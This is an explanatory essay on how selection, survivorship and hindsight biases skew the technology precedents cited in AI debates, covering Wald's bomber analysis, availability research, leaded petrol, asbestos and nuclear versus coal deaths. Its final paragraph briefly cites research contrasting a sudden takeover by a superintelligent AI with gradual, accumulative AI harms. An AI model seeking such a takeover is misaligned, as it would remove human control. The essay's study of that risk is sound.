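# Selection, Survivorship and Hindsight Biases in Choosing Technology Precedents

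## How a list of precedents becomes biased

A technology precedent is a past technology, programme or event that someone cites as evidence about a present one. Precedents are common in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), which writers have called a new printing press, a new electricity and a new steam engine. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton complain in *AI is (not) the new* (2026) that writers usually don't specify which property of the old technology they are comparing. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Hatz reviewed 43 scholarly works that look for lessons in the history of nuclear technology, and judges that nuclear models appear to dominate proposals about global catastrophe.

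A reactor that burns for days is easier to remember than one that ran quietly for forty years and closed, so people probably choose precedents from a skewed sample of the past. A separate error affects how they describe the cases they choose, because anyone who knows the ending tends to describe the beginning differently. Correcting one error doesn't correct the other, since an accurately described case may still be unusual, and a representative set of cases may still be described inaccurately.

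### What a precedent is for

How much the skew matters depends on what the precedents are used to show. A representative sample is necessary to support claims about frequency, such as that one dangerous technology in three ends in disaster, or that feared technologies usually turn out fine.

A single precedent is enough to show that something is possible. After 1945 the great powers seriously discussed handing nuclear materials to an international body with a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The plan failed, but the works that Hatz reviews cite it to show that such a radical proposal can get serious consideration. That would be true even if nobody had proposed anything similar for a hundred other technologies, though one case doesn't show how often such proposals are considered.

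A precedent can also reveal a mechanism. Qadri and colleagues separate the inherent effects of the printing press from those that depended on circumstances. The press by its nature produced thousands of identical copies, which ended the gradual changes introduced by hand-copying. They argue that the split in the Catholic Church also required vernacular translations and princes willing to protect the reformers. To judge whether a new technology will have a similar effect, a reader has to ask whether the same mechanism is present, and one carefully studied case may be enough to identify it. This evidence is still fragile. Hatz notes that several of the nuclear studies include this caveat themselves, since history happened only once and we can't directly observe what would have happened otherwise.

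A list can also become biased because people choose precedents to persuade. *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's survey of 55 analogies for AI, describes a 2011 experiment in which people read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Most people in both groups favoured law-and-order policies, but the majority was smaller in the "virus" group, which gave more weight to public-health policies. The survey also recounts how plaintiffs in copyright lawsuits called AI image generators collage tools, and how others answered that they were more like an art inspector taking measurements; neither side was estimating how often anything happens.

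Hatz mainly finds that much of the nuclear literature uses its precedent to borrow concepts, learn what to avoid, and widen the range of policies that people will discuss, none of which requires close similarity. That seems right as a defence of those purposes, but one use easily turns into another. An author mentions Chernobyl to show that a reactor can explode, then adds Bhopal and the *Challenger* to show that other technologies can fail disastrously too. Each example is legitimate proof that something is possible, but by the end of the paragraph the list feels to the reader like evidence of how often such disasters happen, even though nobody sampled the cases.

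### From event to argument

Before a case can appear in an argument, it has to happen, somebody has to record it, people have to remember it, and a writer has to cite it. Cases drop out at each step, and those that remain change as others retell them.

A *reference class* is the set of past cases to which someone assigns a new case, such as nuclear technologies or inventions that alarmed experts. Disagreements are often really about which class to use, which is called the reference class problem. The *base rate* is the share of that class in which a given outcome occurred. A *sampling frame* is the full list from which an investigator draws cases, and people who cite precedents seldom have one. *Selection bias* is the error that arises when a case's chance of being examined depends on its outcome, or on something linked to its outcome. *Survivorship bias* is selection bias in which people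 examine only the survivors because the failed or vanished cases have dropped out of view.

*Hindsight bias* is judging an outcome to have been more likely, or easier to foresee, once one knows that it happened. *Outcome bias* is rating the quality of a decision by its result, even though the decider had the same information either way. If two managers approve identical launches on identical data and one rocket explodes, hindsight bias makes the explosion look predictable, and outcome bias makes the manager who approved that launch look like the worse engineer.

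### Wald's bombers

The standard illustration of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. Around 1943, Abraham Wald, a mathematician working for the American military in Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, wrote a series of memoranda on how to estimate the danger of a hit when only the planes that came back can be inspected. The Center for Naval Analyses (CNA) published them as Wald (1980), *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*.

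His fifth memorandum contains an example with invented figures, in which 359 of 400 bombers return with a total of 202 hits. The engines make up 26.9% of the plane's exposed area but have only 39 of the hits (19.3%), while the fuselage makes up 34.6% of the area and has 78 (38.6%). If bullets land in proportion to area, some engine hits are missing from the count because the planes that took them did not return. Counting only the hits on returning planes makes the fuselage look like the part in need of armour.

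Wald then puts numbers on the missing planes. He first finds the average chance $q$ that a plane survives a hit. In the example 240 bombers come home untouched, so 160 must have taken at least one hit, on the assumption that only enemy fire brings planes down. If every hit is equally survivable, the planes that return with two hits are a fraction $q^2$ of all those that took two, and dividing by $q^2$ recovers the original number. With 68, 29, 12 and 10 planes returning with one, two, three and four hits, this gives

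$$\frac{68}{q}+\frac{29}{q^2}+\frac{12}{q^3}+\frac{10}{q^4}=160,$$

and $q$ comes out at about 0.85. For any one part, the chance of surviving a hit there is $q$ times the part's share of observed hits, divided by its share of the area. For the engines that is 0.85 × 0.193 / 0.269, or 0.61. So a hit on an engine brings the plane down 39% of the time. The same sum for the fuselage gives 5%.

Wald's method requires the number of planes that took off, which is a sampling frame, and the pattern of hits before any plane has been lost. Both must come from a source other than the returning planes. He states that the returning planes alone cannot show both the pattern of hits and the danger of each hit. If a plane has two areas and all the holes on the returning planes are in the first, bullets may never strike the second, or every bullet that strikes it may be fatal. The returning planes would look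 the same in either case. Wald proposed getting the pattern from the known spread of the enemy's guns, or firing dummy bullets at a plane and counting the hits.

In the more dramatic popular version, generals want to armour the parts with the most holes, Wald tells them to armour the parts with none, and they take his advice. The mathematician Casselman looked for evidence of this in *The Legend of Abraham Wald* and at first found only the highly technical memoranda and two vague mentions in a memoir by W. Allen Wallis, who had directed the research group. Casselman softens his verdict in a postscript. Wallis had also published a short rejoinder in 1980, in which he recalled that the military was "inclined to provide protection" for the parts with the most hits on returning planes. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians Survivorship Bias and Sequential Analysis*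 (2020) reprints the passage.

A witness described the mistake nearly four decades later, but no witness described the confrontation in which a general changed his mind. Casselman adds that Wald wrote nothing about what the military should do. That is slightly overstated, since Wald wrote in the final memorandum that its results can serve as "guides for locating protective armor". But the memorandum uses hypothetical data and is far from showing that a general changed his mind. CNA reports that analysts later applied Wald's method to data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

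The story of Wald's work has kept changing as it is retold. The well-known drawing of an aeroplane covered in red dots isn't his. *Retrieving the Baby* (2026), a paper on the philosophy of physics, takes it from Wikipedia and credits two contributors there. *Biases in Data Science Lifecycle* (2020) leaves Wald out and says that researchers at the Center for Naval Analyses recommended armour in the wrong places, although the Center was the organisation that rescued his memoranda.

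The memoranda only just survived. According to Casselman, Wallis found a box of wartime papers when he moved out of his house around 1980 and took it to Phil DePoy at CNA. DePoy read everything, decided that most of it was not worth preserving, and kept Wald's papers. People compiling lists of precedents can no longer draw on the rest.

### The odds formula

The effect of selection on a list of precedents comes down to one line of arithmetic. It is easiest in odds, meaning the number of cases with an outcome divided by the number without it. Call the share of cases that make it all the way from event to argument the *citation rate*, and let it differ between disasters and everything else. Then

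$$\text{observed odds}=\text{true odds}\times\frac{\text{citation rate of disasters}}{\text{citation rate of the rest}}.$$

The formula comes from dividing the number of disasters on the list by the number of other cases on it. Each number is the true total multiplied by the rate at which cases of that kind are cited. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 technologies end in disaster, and that people remember 90% of the disasters and 10% of the rest.

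| | Disasters | Others | Total | Share of disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All technologies | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Remembered technologies | 45 | 95 | 140 | 32% |

The true odds are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. Multiplying by the ratio of citation rates, which is 9, gives observed odds of 9 to 19, or 45 to 95. Someone who reasons carefully from every remembered case will therefore estimate the danger at about six times its real level.

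Wald's equation has the same structure, with survival in place of citation. By area, his engines and fuselage should take hits in the ratio 35 to 45, or 0.78. The chances of surviving those hits are 0.61 and 0.95, a ratio of 0.64. Multiply the two and the answer is 0.50, which is the 39 hits to 78 on the returning planes. (They have to agree, because Wald got the survival chances from those same hits.)

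The two citation rates affect the expected share of disasters only through their ratio. If people forgot half of what they now remember, evenly across both groups, the list would shrink to about 70 cases and the share of disasters would stay at 32%. The smaller sample would add noise to the estimate but no bias. If there were twice as many technologies and the citation rates stayed the same, people would have 280 precedents and the same wrong answer, presumably with more confidence in it. If both groups had a citation rate of 10%, the expected share would be the correct 5%.

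Small preferences at each stage also multiply. Suppose disasters are one and a half times as likely as other cases to be recorded, twice as likely to be remembered once recorded, and three times as likely to be cited once remembered. Together, these preferences make disasters nine times as likely to be cited. The bias can also run the other way, as when people inspect only the planes that returned and miss the ones that were lost. If people remember 10% of the disasters and 90% of the other cases, a pool of 50 disasters and 950 other cases produces a list with 5 disasters among 860 cases, or 0.6%.

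Someone who can estimate the citation rates can run the formula backwards:

$$\text{true odds}=\text{observed odds}\times\frac{\text{citation rate of the rest}}{\text{citation rate of disasters}}.$$

The list has 45 disasters and 95 other cases, so disasters make up 32% of it. If disasters are 9 times as likely as other cases to make the list, the true odds are 45/95 divided by 9, which is again 1 to 19, or 5%. In practice nobody knows that the ratio is 9. If the best estimate is that it lies between 3 and 20, the true share is between about 2% and 14%. That range is wide, but all of it is well below 32%. Anyone who accepts the 32% is also assuming a ratio, because that figure is correct only if the ratio is 1.

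The list alone cannot show how often disasters are remembered relative to uneventful cases. If it contains many disasters, that could mean that disasters are common or that uneventful cases are easily forgotten. Wald saw the same problem with the hits on returning aircraft. As an equivalent of his dummy bullets, an investigator could take a narrow field with complete records and count how many of the disasters, and how many of the uneventful cases, appear in later writing.

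The correction can't fix some lists. If hindsight has turned an ambiguous episode into a disaster, the episode is misclassified before anyone starts counting. If a list contains only disasters, the observed odds of disaster are infinite, and dividing them by 9, or even by 9,000, leaves them infinite.

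## Why famous disasters become the standard precedents

The citation rates in the odds formula are guesses for technologies. Psychologists have measured similar rates for names heard on a tape and for causes of death, because they could compare what people remembered with a full count.

### Judging frequency by what comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the *availability heuristic*. It usually works because common things are easier to recall than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes examples memorable.

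In one of their studies, people listened to a recording of 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex, such as Richard Nixon, and 20 of less famous people of the other. Afterwards 99 listeners judged whether they had heard more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners wrote down the names they could remember, and on average they recalled 12.3 of the 19 famous names (65%) and 8.4 of the 20 others (42%). The recall rate for famous names was only about 1.5 times as high, but that was enough to turn a true ratio of 19 to 20 into a remembered ratio of about 3 to 2.

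Tversky and Kahneman also imagine a clinician judging whether a patient will attempt suicide. Past patients who attempted it are the easiest to remember, and nearly all of them were severely depressed, so the clinician concludes that severe depression makes an attempt likely. Only a minority of depressed patients attempt suicide, but the clinician doesn't think of the rest. Someone makes the same mistake by recalling Bhopal, Chernobyl and the *Challenger*, noticing that people had dismissed warnings before each of them, and concluding that dismissed warnings usually end in disaster.

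### Causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, looked for this effect in judgments of 41 causes of death in the United States. They asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters which cause in each of 106 pairs killed more people, and by what factor. Participants could generally pick the right cause if it killed at least twice as many people as the other, but they often failed when the difference was smaller. Stroke killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose stroke.

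A further 74 people estimated the yearly deaths from each cause directly. The researchers told one group that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000 Americans a year, and these are some of that group's average estimates:

| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
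| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |

People made two errors in these estimates. They overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, so their estimates covered too narrow a range. They also rated some causes far above others that were about equally common. The group underestimated homicide, at less than half the true figure, but its estimate was still about twice what its general pattern predicts for a cause that common. Its estimate for diabetes was about a third of what the pattern predicts. The second error looks like an effect of availability. Floods, tornadoes and homicide came out too high relative to the pattern, and asthma, diabetes, stroke and tuberculosis came out too low.

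Lichtenstein and colleagues then went through 184 days of their local newspaper, the Eugene *Register-Guard*, from 1975. It reported 278 deaths by homicide and 111 from all diseases together, and it never mentioned 19 of the 41 causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. Disease killed about 92 times as many Americans as homicide did, so relative to the national totals the paper reported homicides at roughly 230 times the rate of deaths from disease. (The invented example in the previous section had a ratio of 9.)

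Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic published a fuller study of newspaper coverage in 1979. As quoted in *Charting Death*, they found about three times as many articles on homicide as on all diseases, and the homicide articles tended to be more than twice as long. The quoted passage also gives a ratio of almost 1,000 disease deaths to each homicide, but the ratio in the 1978 data is 92.

Later comparisons found a similar mismatch. The World Economic Forum's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2019) describes a comparison by Shen's team of causes of death in the United States with Google searches and with mentions in the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*. Heart disease accounted for about a third of the deaths but 2–3% of the coverage. In *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*, Gardiner and Allan report newer University of Pennsylvania research in which homicide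 and terrorism received more coverage than the chronic diseases that cause 70% of American deaths.

These newer studies have a small selection problem of their own. Shen's team took the ten leading causes of death and added terrorism, homicide and drug overdoses. Our World in Data, which repeated the comparison with deaths from 2023, says it included terrorism because the media often cover it. The mismatch between coverage and deaths is real for each cause, but a list that includes causes because they are in the news will show uneven coverage. Lichtenstein and colleagues avoided this by choosing causes that spanned the range of death rates.

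It is less clear that newspapers cause the misjudgments. In the 1978 data, news coverage and the number of people killed at once both predicted which causes of death people placed too high, but that is a correlation. *How do people judge risks* compared several explanations and found that recall of cases in people's own social circles best fitted their answers, while media exposure "played a negligible role". That is a serious objection to blaming the press for what people believe about asthma. The objection probably matters less for technology precedents, because hardly anyone has a relative who died in a reactor accident, so people can recall little beyond what they have read or watched.

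Warning people didn't help. Lichtenstein and colleagues told 30 students that publicity and vividness distort estimates of how common different causes of death are, and asked them to avoid this. Across 31 pairs of causes, the warned students came closest on 10, an unwarned group on 12 and the original participants on 9. An author who knows about availability bias and tries to avoid it will probably still choose much the same precedents.

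### Dread and signal value

Some deaths also frighten people more than others. *Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) used ratings of 81 hazards on 18 characteristics, such as whether people choose the exposure and whether scientists understand the risk. Many of the ratings were correlated, so Slovic condensed most of them into two factors and plotted the hazards along them.

The first factor, dread, covers *dread risks*, which are hazards that people perceive as catastrophic, uncontrollable and involuntary. The second factor, the unknown, covers hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. Nuclear reactor accidents rank high on both factors, handguns rank high only on dread, and bicycles rank low on both.

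People can dread a technology without overestimating how many deaths it usually causes. In surveys by the same research group, students and League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. Yet the students and League members gave it a very low number of deaths for an ordinary year. They were worried about a year with a disaster. Comparisons of deaths per unit of electricity, in which coal does far worse than nuclear power, therefore don't address that worry.

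Slovic used the map to explain why some accidents have effects out of proportion to their death tolls. He argued that an accident has *signal value* when people take it as a warning about what may come next. A train wreck can kill many people and change little outside their families, because people believe they understand trains. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor killed nobody at the time, yet it led to stricter regulation and much higher costs across the nuclear industry.

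Reacting strongly to an early accident can be reasonable. After a thousand train wrecks, one more hardly changes the estimated danger of trains, but a partial meltdown after only a few hundred reactor-years changes the estimate for reactors a great deal. The problem is that the first accident remains the best known even after engineers have thousands of reactor-years to count, when it is only one data point among many.

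### How concern feeds on itself

Availability and dread shape how individuals judge risk. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, 1999) explains how a whole society can converge on the same few cases. In an *availability cascade*, talk about a danger makes it seem more plausible, which leads more people to talk about it.

One of their main examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, that stood beside a buried chemical dump. The process goes roughly like this:

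1. Something draws attention to a possible danger. At Love Canal, local reporters wrote about chemicals seeping into basements.
2. Most people can't assess the danger themselves, so they treat other people's concern as evidence. Each newly worried person then adds to the apparent evidence for the next one, even if none of them has learned anything new.
3. People who have doubts keep them quiet, because doubting looks callous. Kuran and Sunstein treat this reputational pressure as a separate force from the informational one.
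4. The danger comes up more and more often, which makes it easier to recall, and people take that ease as a sign that it is common.
5. Activists and others with a stake, whom Kuran and Sunstein call *availability entrepreneurs*, work to keep the case in the news.
6. Officials respond. The government evacuated residents, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law on cleaning up toxic waste. Hearings and laws produce further coverage.

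The last step matters most for precedents because a cascade leaves behind hearings, commission reports, a statute and books. A writer looking for a toxic waste case thirty years later therefore finds Love Canal first. A dump that leaked just as badly but didn't set off a cascade may have left only a file in a county office.

Kuran and Sunstein think the alarm over Love Canal was greater than the evidence of harm justified, though they accept that a cascade can also draw attention to a real and neglected danger. But their main examples are all alarms that caught on. To learn what sets off a cascade, we would also need to study alarms that began the same way but died out. Without that comparison, it is easy to use "cascade" to mean public concern one considers excessive.

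### Which precedents AI writers use

Famous disasters do not feature heavily in the two main reviews of writing about AI, which suggests that they are not its standard precedents. The Institute for Law & AI's survey sorts 55 analogies by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what people use it for, or its side effects. Most compare AI to things that are not precedents, such as a brain, a black box, an alien or a parrot. Only a handful refer to past technologies or events, including fire, electricity, the internal combustion engine, nuclear weapons and the industrial revolution, and the survey names no industrial accident.

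Hatz covers a single precedent in depth. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that combined "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "nuclear governance", "arms control", "IAEA" (the International Atomic Energy Agency) and "nonproliferation", then checked the reference lists of the works she selected. She included only works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain.

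The 43 works fall into four groups. One covers the years around the first bomb, including the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research secret. The other three cover deterrence and arms races, treaties and international agencies, and domestic safety rules. Reactor safety matters mainly in the last group, which Hatz describes as relatively new. So the nuclear precedent in this literature is mostly the bomb and the institutions built around it, and reactor accidents play a minor role.

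That loosely fits the availability account, since nuclear weapons are about as dreadful as a technology can be. But writers who chose precedents purely for relevance might well end up with the same list. Hatz reports that authors often choose the nuclear case because of the scale of the possible harm, and because both technologies are dual-use and strategically important.

Neither review measures how often writers cite each precedent, so neither can settle this. The Institute for Law & AI calls its survey non-exhaustive and gives each analogy one row, however many people have used it. Every work in Hatz's sample is about nuclear matters because she searched for nuclear terms. She bases her remark that nuclear models appear dominant on two other reviews, which cover proposals for governing AI. Neither the Institute's survey nor Hatz's review has a full list of technologies to compare citations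 against, so the size of the skew in this literature is unknown.

### When the worst cases are the right ones

Someone might accept all of this and still defend using disasters as precedents, because an engineer designing a dam wants to know about the worst flood and has little use for a representative sample of rainy days.

Famous disasters are the right precedents for judging how bad things can get, since one case is enough to show that a loss of that size is possible. But people tend to treat a past disaster as the worst that can happen, when it shows only that the worst case is at least that bad. Tversky and Kahneman quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that managers on flood plains seemed to take recent floods as the largest loss they needed to worry about. Someone who relies on famous disasters may underestimate the worst case while overestimating how often bad cases occur.

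The defence is also right when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose the chance of a loss greater than $x$ falls in proportion to $x^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is above 1. The largest fraction $p$ of events then accounts for this share of the total loss:

$$p^{\,1-1/\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=1.2$, the worst 1% of events cause 46% of all the harm. With $\alpha=3$, they cause less than 5%. Earthquakes are closer to the first case, since a few of them cause most earthquake deaths, while deaths from car crashes are spread over many small events. When the tail is heavy, studying only the worst few cases covers much of the problem. Whether a new technology's harms are distributed like those of earthquakes or car crashes depends on its mechanism. We can't tell from a list of disasters, because the list would look alarming either way.

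Even with a heavy tail, expected harm is the frequency of disasters multiplied by their size, and the list gives only the size. In the earlier pool of 1,000 technologies, 50 end in disaster. If each disaster causes 1,000 units of harm and every other case causes 1, disasters account for 98% of the harm, and the average per technology is about 51. Someone who relies on the remembered cases, 32% of which are disasters, will estimate the average at about 322, roughly six times the true figure. If a disaster caused only 2 units of harm, the same remembered cases would give an average of 1.32 instead of 1.05, an error of 26%. A heavier tail is a stronger reason to study disasters, but it also makes the estimate more sensitive to errors in their frequency, which should therefore come from another source.

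## Why slow and diffuse harms are seldom cited

Besides the harmless technologies discussed so far, people forget technologies that did enormous harm, if the harm came slowly and fell on many people a little at a time. Leaving those cases out makes technology look safer than it was. Famous disasters have the opposite effect, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

### Long latency and statistical victims

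Gradual harms usually have a long latency, the gap between exposure and illness. Someone who breathes asbestos dust at twenty may fall ill at sixty, when the factory has closed and its managers are dead. Most of these illnesses also have other causes. If a smoker who once worked with asbestos gets lung cancer, neither he nor his doctor can tell for certain which of the two caused it. Epidemiologists can show that a group of workers has more cancers than a similar group elsewhere, and roughly how many more, but they can't identify the workers who would otherwise have stayed healthy. These workers are *statistical victims*. Slow harms also have no single date to commemorate. Newspapers mark the anniversary of Chernobyl every April, but leaded petrol has no equivalent.

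The literary scholar Rob Nixon calls such harms "slow violence", which he defines in *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011) as "a violence of delayed destruction that is dispersed across time and space". He contrasts burning towers and tsunamis with disasters that "star nobody". He also argues that politicians keep putting off laws against slow harms because such laws seldom produce results before the next election.

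Much of Nixon's idea of slow violence restates the reasons above more vividly. Uneven Earth's *Slow violence* (2021) calls it "ultimately a concept of narrative", but naming the stories that are hard to tell doesn't explain why they are hard to tell. Nixon also argues that the main casualties are poor people, whose illnesses often go undiagnosed and whose deaths nobody counts. If he is right, we would expect writers to cite a slow harm to a rich suburb more often than an equally slow harm to a poor district, and someone could test that.

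He also points out that sudden events can have slow effects that people leave out. The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, and Nixon describes babies born there with fatal deformities well into the 1980s, long after the tests had ended. HVL's *Rob Nixon* highlights his example of Bhopal, where the gas killed thousands in 1984 and the pollution will affect residents for decades. A list of disasters that includes Bhopal can still understate the harm if it counts only the deaths from the gas.

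Nixon draws heavily on writers who managed to publicise a slow harm, such as Rachel Carson on the pesticide DDT, so his evidence can't show how many other slow harms went unnoticed. His term "slow violence" also suggests a culprit, and some of these harms don't have one.

### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors (GM) wanted to stop its new engines from knocking, and its chemist Thomas Midgley found that tetraethyl lead worked. Needleman and Gee (2013), in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, trace the warnings that followed. In 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. The Surgeon General asked GM's chairman whether anyone had considered public health. Midgley replied that GM had considered it very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", and that the average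 street would probably have too little lead to detect.

The first deaths from tetraethyl lead were sudden. In October 1924 Ernest Oelgert, who worked with the compound at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey, began hallucinating and died within days. Four colleagues died soon afterwards, and 35 more had severe neurological symptoms. At least six workers had already died at two other plants. Newspapers ran headlines about "mad gas", and New York banned leaded gasoline.

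The companies replied that workers might be at risk, partly through their own carelessness, but that the public was not. The day after the fifth death, the US Bureau of Mines published animal tests that supported the companies. GM had paid for the tests, and the Bureau had agreed to submit drafts for approval to the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive. Critics said the Bureau had tested too few animals for too short a time.

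At a conference in 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". The following year an official committee found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed.

The history of leaded gasoline is close to a natural experiment on attention, because the same additive killed about a dozen workers within a short time and harmed millions of children over decades. The press and the authorities reacted to the deaths within days, but took about fifty years to act on the harm to children. The sudden deaths may have made the slow harm easier to dismiss, because the companies could present lead poisoning as a factory problem.

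For decades nearly all the research came from the industry and scientists it paid. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, describes an 80-year contest between the outlook of the industry, whose spokesman was Kehoe, and that of public health, represented by Patterson. The industry maintained that the lead in people's bodies was normal. In the 1960s and 1970s independent scientists showed that human activity had raised it to hundreds of times its pre-industrial level. In the mid-1970s, when its use peaked, leaded petrol released about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year in both the United States and Europe.

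Health evidence was only part of the reason leaded petrol was phased out. New cars needed catalytic converters, and lead ruins the platinum in them. According to the Oxford Lead Symposium, the US Environmental Protection Agency also regulated lead on health grounds, because it feared that someone would invent a converter without platinum, and it then defeated the industry's legal challenge.

Even the end of leaded petrol has no clear date. Environmental History reports that it was off the American market by 1986 and banned in Europe by 2000, but the full American ban on its use in road vehicles took effect in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

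Estimates of the damage are recent and rough. The Nation (2000) calculated that about 68 million young American children had toxic exposures to lead from petrol between 1927 and 1987. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points in total, or roughly 2.6 each. No national survey measured lead in blood before 1976, so they inferred earlier levels from petrol use. Their total also includes losses due to lead from paint and other sources.

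Nobody would notice a loss of 2.6 IQ points in a particular child. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so if everyone lost exactly 2.6 points, the share of people scoring below 70 would rise from 2.3% to 3.4%. About a third of the people scoring below 70 would do so because of lead, but no test could identify which people those were.

Lead also damages adults' hearts and blood vessels. *Global health burden and cost of lead exposure in children and adults* (Larsen and Sánchez-Triana, 2023) estimates that lead killed 5.5 million people worldwide in 2019 (95% interval 2.3 to 8.3 million). The Global Burden of Disease study had estimated about 900,000 deaths for the same year, largely because it counted only the deaths that lead causes by raising blood pressure. Neither estimate separates the effects of past petrol fumes from those of batteries, paint and cookware, so a writer who wants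 to compare leaded petrol's death toll with Bhopal's won't find a reliable figure.

### Asbestos and the collection of missed warnings

Asbestos took even longer. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898. Britain regulated the dust in 1931 and banned the last type of asbestos in 1999. People will keep dying for decades because mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure.

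The length of the delay depends on which warning counts as the first. Deane was describing damage to the lungs of workers in dusty rooms, and researchers did not firmly link asbestos to mesothelioma until 1960. Counting from 1960 gives a delay of 39 years. Deane's warning stands out now because we know she was right, but an official in 1898 would have read it alongside reports on other dusty trades.

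The chapter by Needleman and Gee comes from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second of two volumes. The first (2001) covers asbestos. Most of the cases are what the agency calls false negatives, in which early warnings existed but nobody took preventive action. An editor chose the second volume's topics with colleagues and scientific advisers, and invited authors who had already studied them extensively.

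The twelve lessons from the first volume include long-term health monitoring and avoiding "paralysis by analysis". They are sensible advice for avoiding the failures in the book. But the book generally included historical cases because the hazards proved real, so it can't show how often early warnings turn out to be right. The agency acknowledged the gap and added a chapter on false alarms in 2013.

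### Deaths per unit of electricity

Researchers can directly compare the sudden and slow harms of generating electricity by estimating deaths per terawatt-hour (TWh), the electricity that about 150,000 Europeans use in a year. Markandya and Wilkinson (2007), in *Electricity generation and health*, used European studies that modelled how pollution spreads from power stations, how many people breathe it and how much it raises their risk of dying. They added accident deaths, including those in mining.

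| Deaths per TWh | Air pollution | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 24.5 | 0.12 |
| Oil | 18.4 | 0.03 |
| Gas | 2.8 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear | 0.05 | 0.02 |

They published before the Fukushima accident. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data later estimated deaths from nuclear accidents again, counting 433 from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima, where nearly all the deaths came from the evacuation. Dividing the total by the roughly 97,000 TWh that reactors had generated since 1965 gives about 0.03 deaths per TWh.

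Counting only accidents makes coal look about four times as deadly as nuclear power. Including air pollution from both makes it roughly 300 times as deadly, because accidents cause only about 0.5% of coal's deaths.

One objection is that the coal deaths come from a model, while the Chernobyl figure leaves out most of the later cancers that a model would predict. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues projected in 2006 that Chernobyl would cause about 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe by 2065. Using their figure raises the nuclear rate, with air pollution included, to about 0.24, but the coal rate is still about 100 times higher. The coal figure assumes European pollution controls, so it is probably too low for much of the world. These figures don't show how likely a much worse reactor accident is, which is what worries people who regard reactors as a dread risk.

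### Which slow harms writers do cite

Some slow harms are often cited as precedents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, takes its three main historical cases from tobacco, fossil fuels and the internet. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. It is partly a reply to an earlier article that Bommasani co-wrote, so both sides of a dispute about evidence in AI policy cite tobacco as a precedent.

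Writers who cite tobacco and fossil fuels as precedents mostly focus on the companies' deception. Bommasani and Singer's team quote a tobacco executive's statement that "doubt is our product", and report that ExxonMobil's own scientists modelled global warming accurately while the company publicly called such projections speculative. The tobacco case also has specific events to cite, including the Surgeon General's report of 1964 and a 1998 settlement that cost the companies an estimated $200 billion or more over 25 years. Lawsuits made the documents public and turned a slow harm into a story with clear events and someone to blame.

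A slow harm is less likely to be cited when there is no wrongdoer to blame. The World Health Organization attributes about three million deaths a year to smoke from household cooking fires, but no company hid the evidence, and cooking smoke hardly ever appears in lists of technology precedents.

The claim that slow harms are neglected is therefore too broad. Policy writers do cite them, but they favour cases in which somebody lied. Such cases support an argument for transparency, and Bommasani and colleagues say they don't mean to suggest that AI companies share the tobacco industry's motives. But these cases are a poor guide to how often slow harms occur, or to harms that develop while everyone is honest. The playbook cases also include only industries that were wrong when they asked for more evidence, so they show that such requests can be a delaying tactic, but not that they usually are.

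Casper and colleagues argue that regulators who wait for evidence will neglect whatever is hard to measure, and leaded petrol posed a similar problem. Yet when they warn that a good safety record can mislead engineers, they cite sudden disasters, the *Challenger* and a possible "Chernobyl moment" for AI.

### Gradual harm from AI

Some researchers argue that AI itself could do its worst damage gradually. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with "accumulative" risk. Under accumulative risk, smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance and job losses, weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

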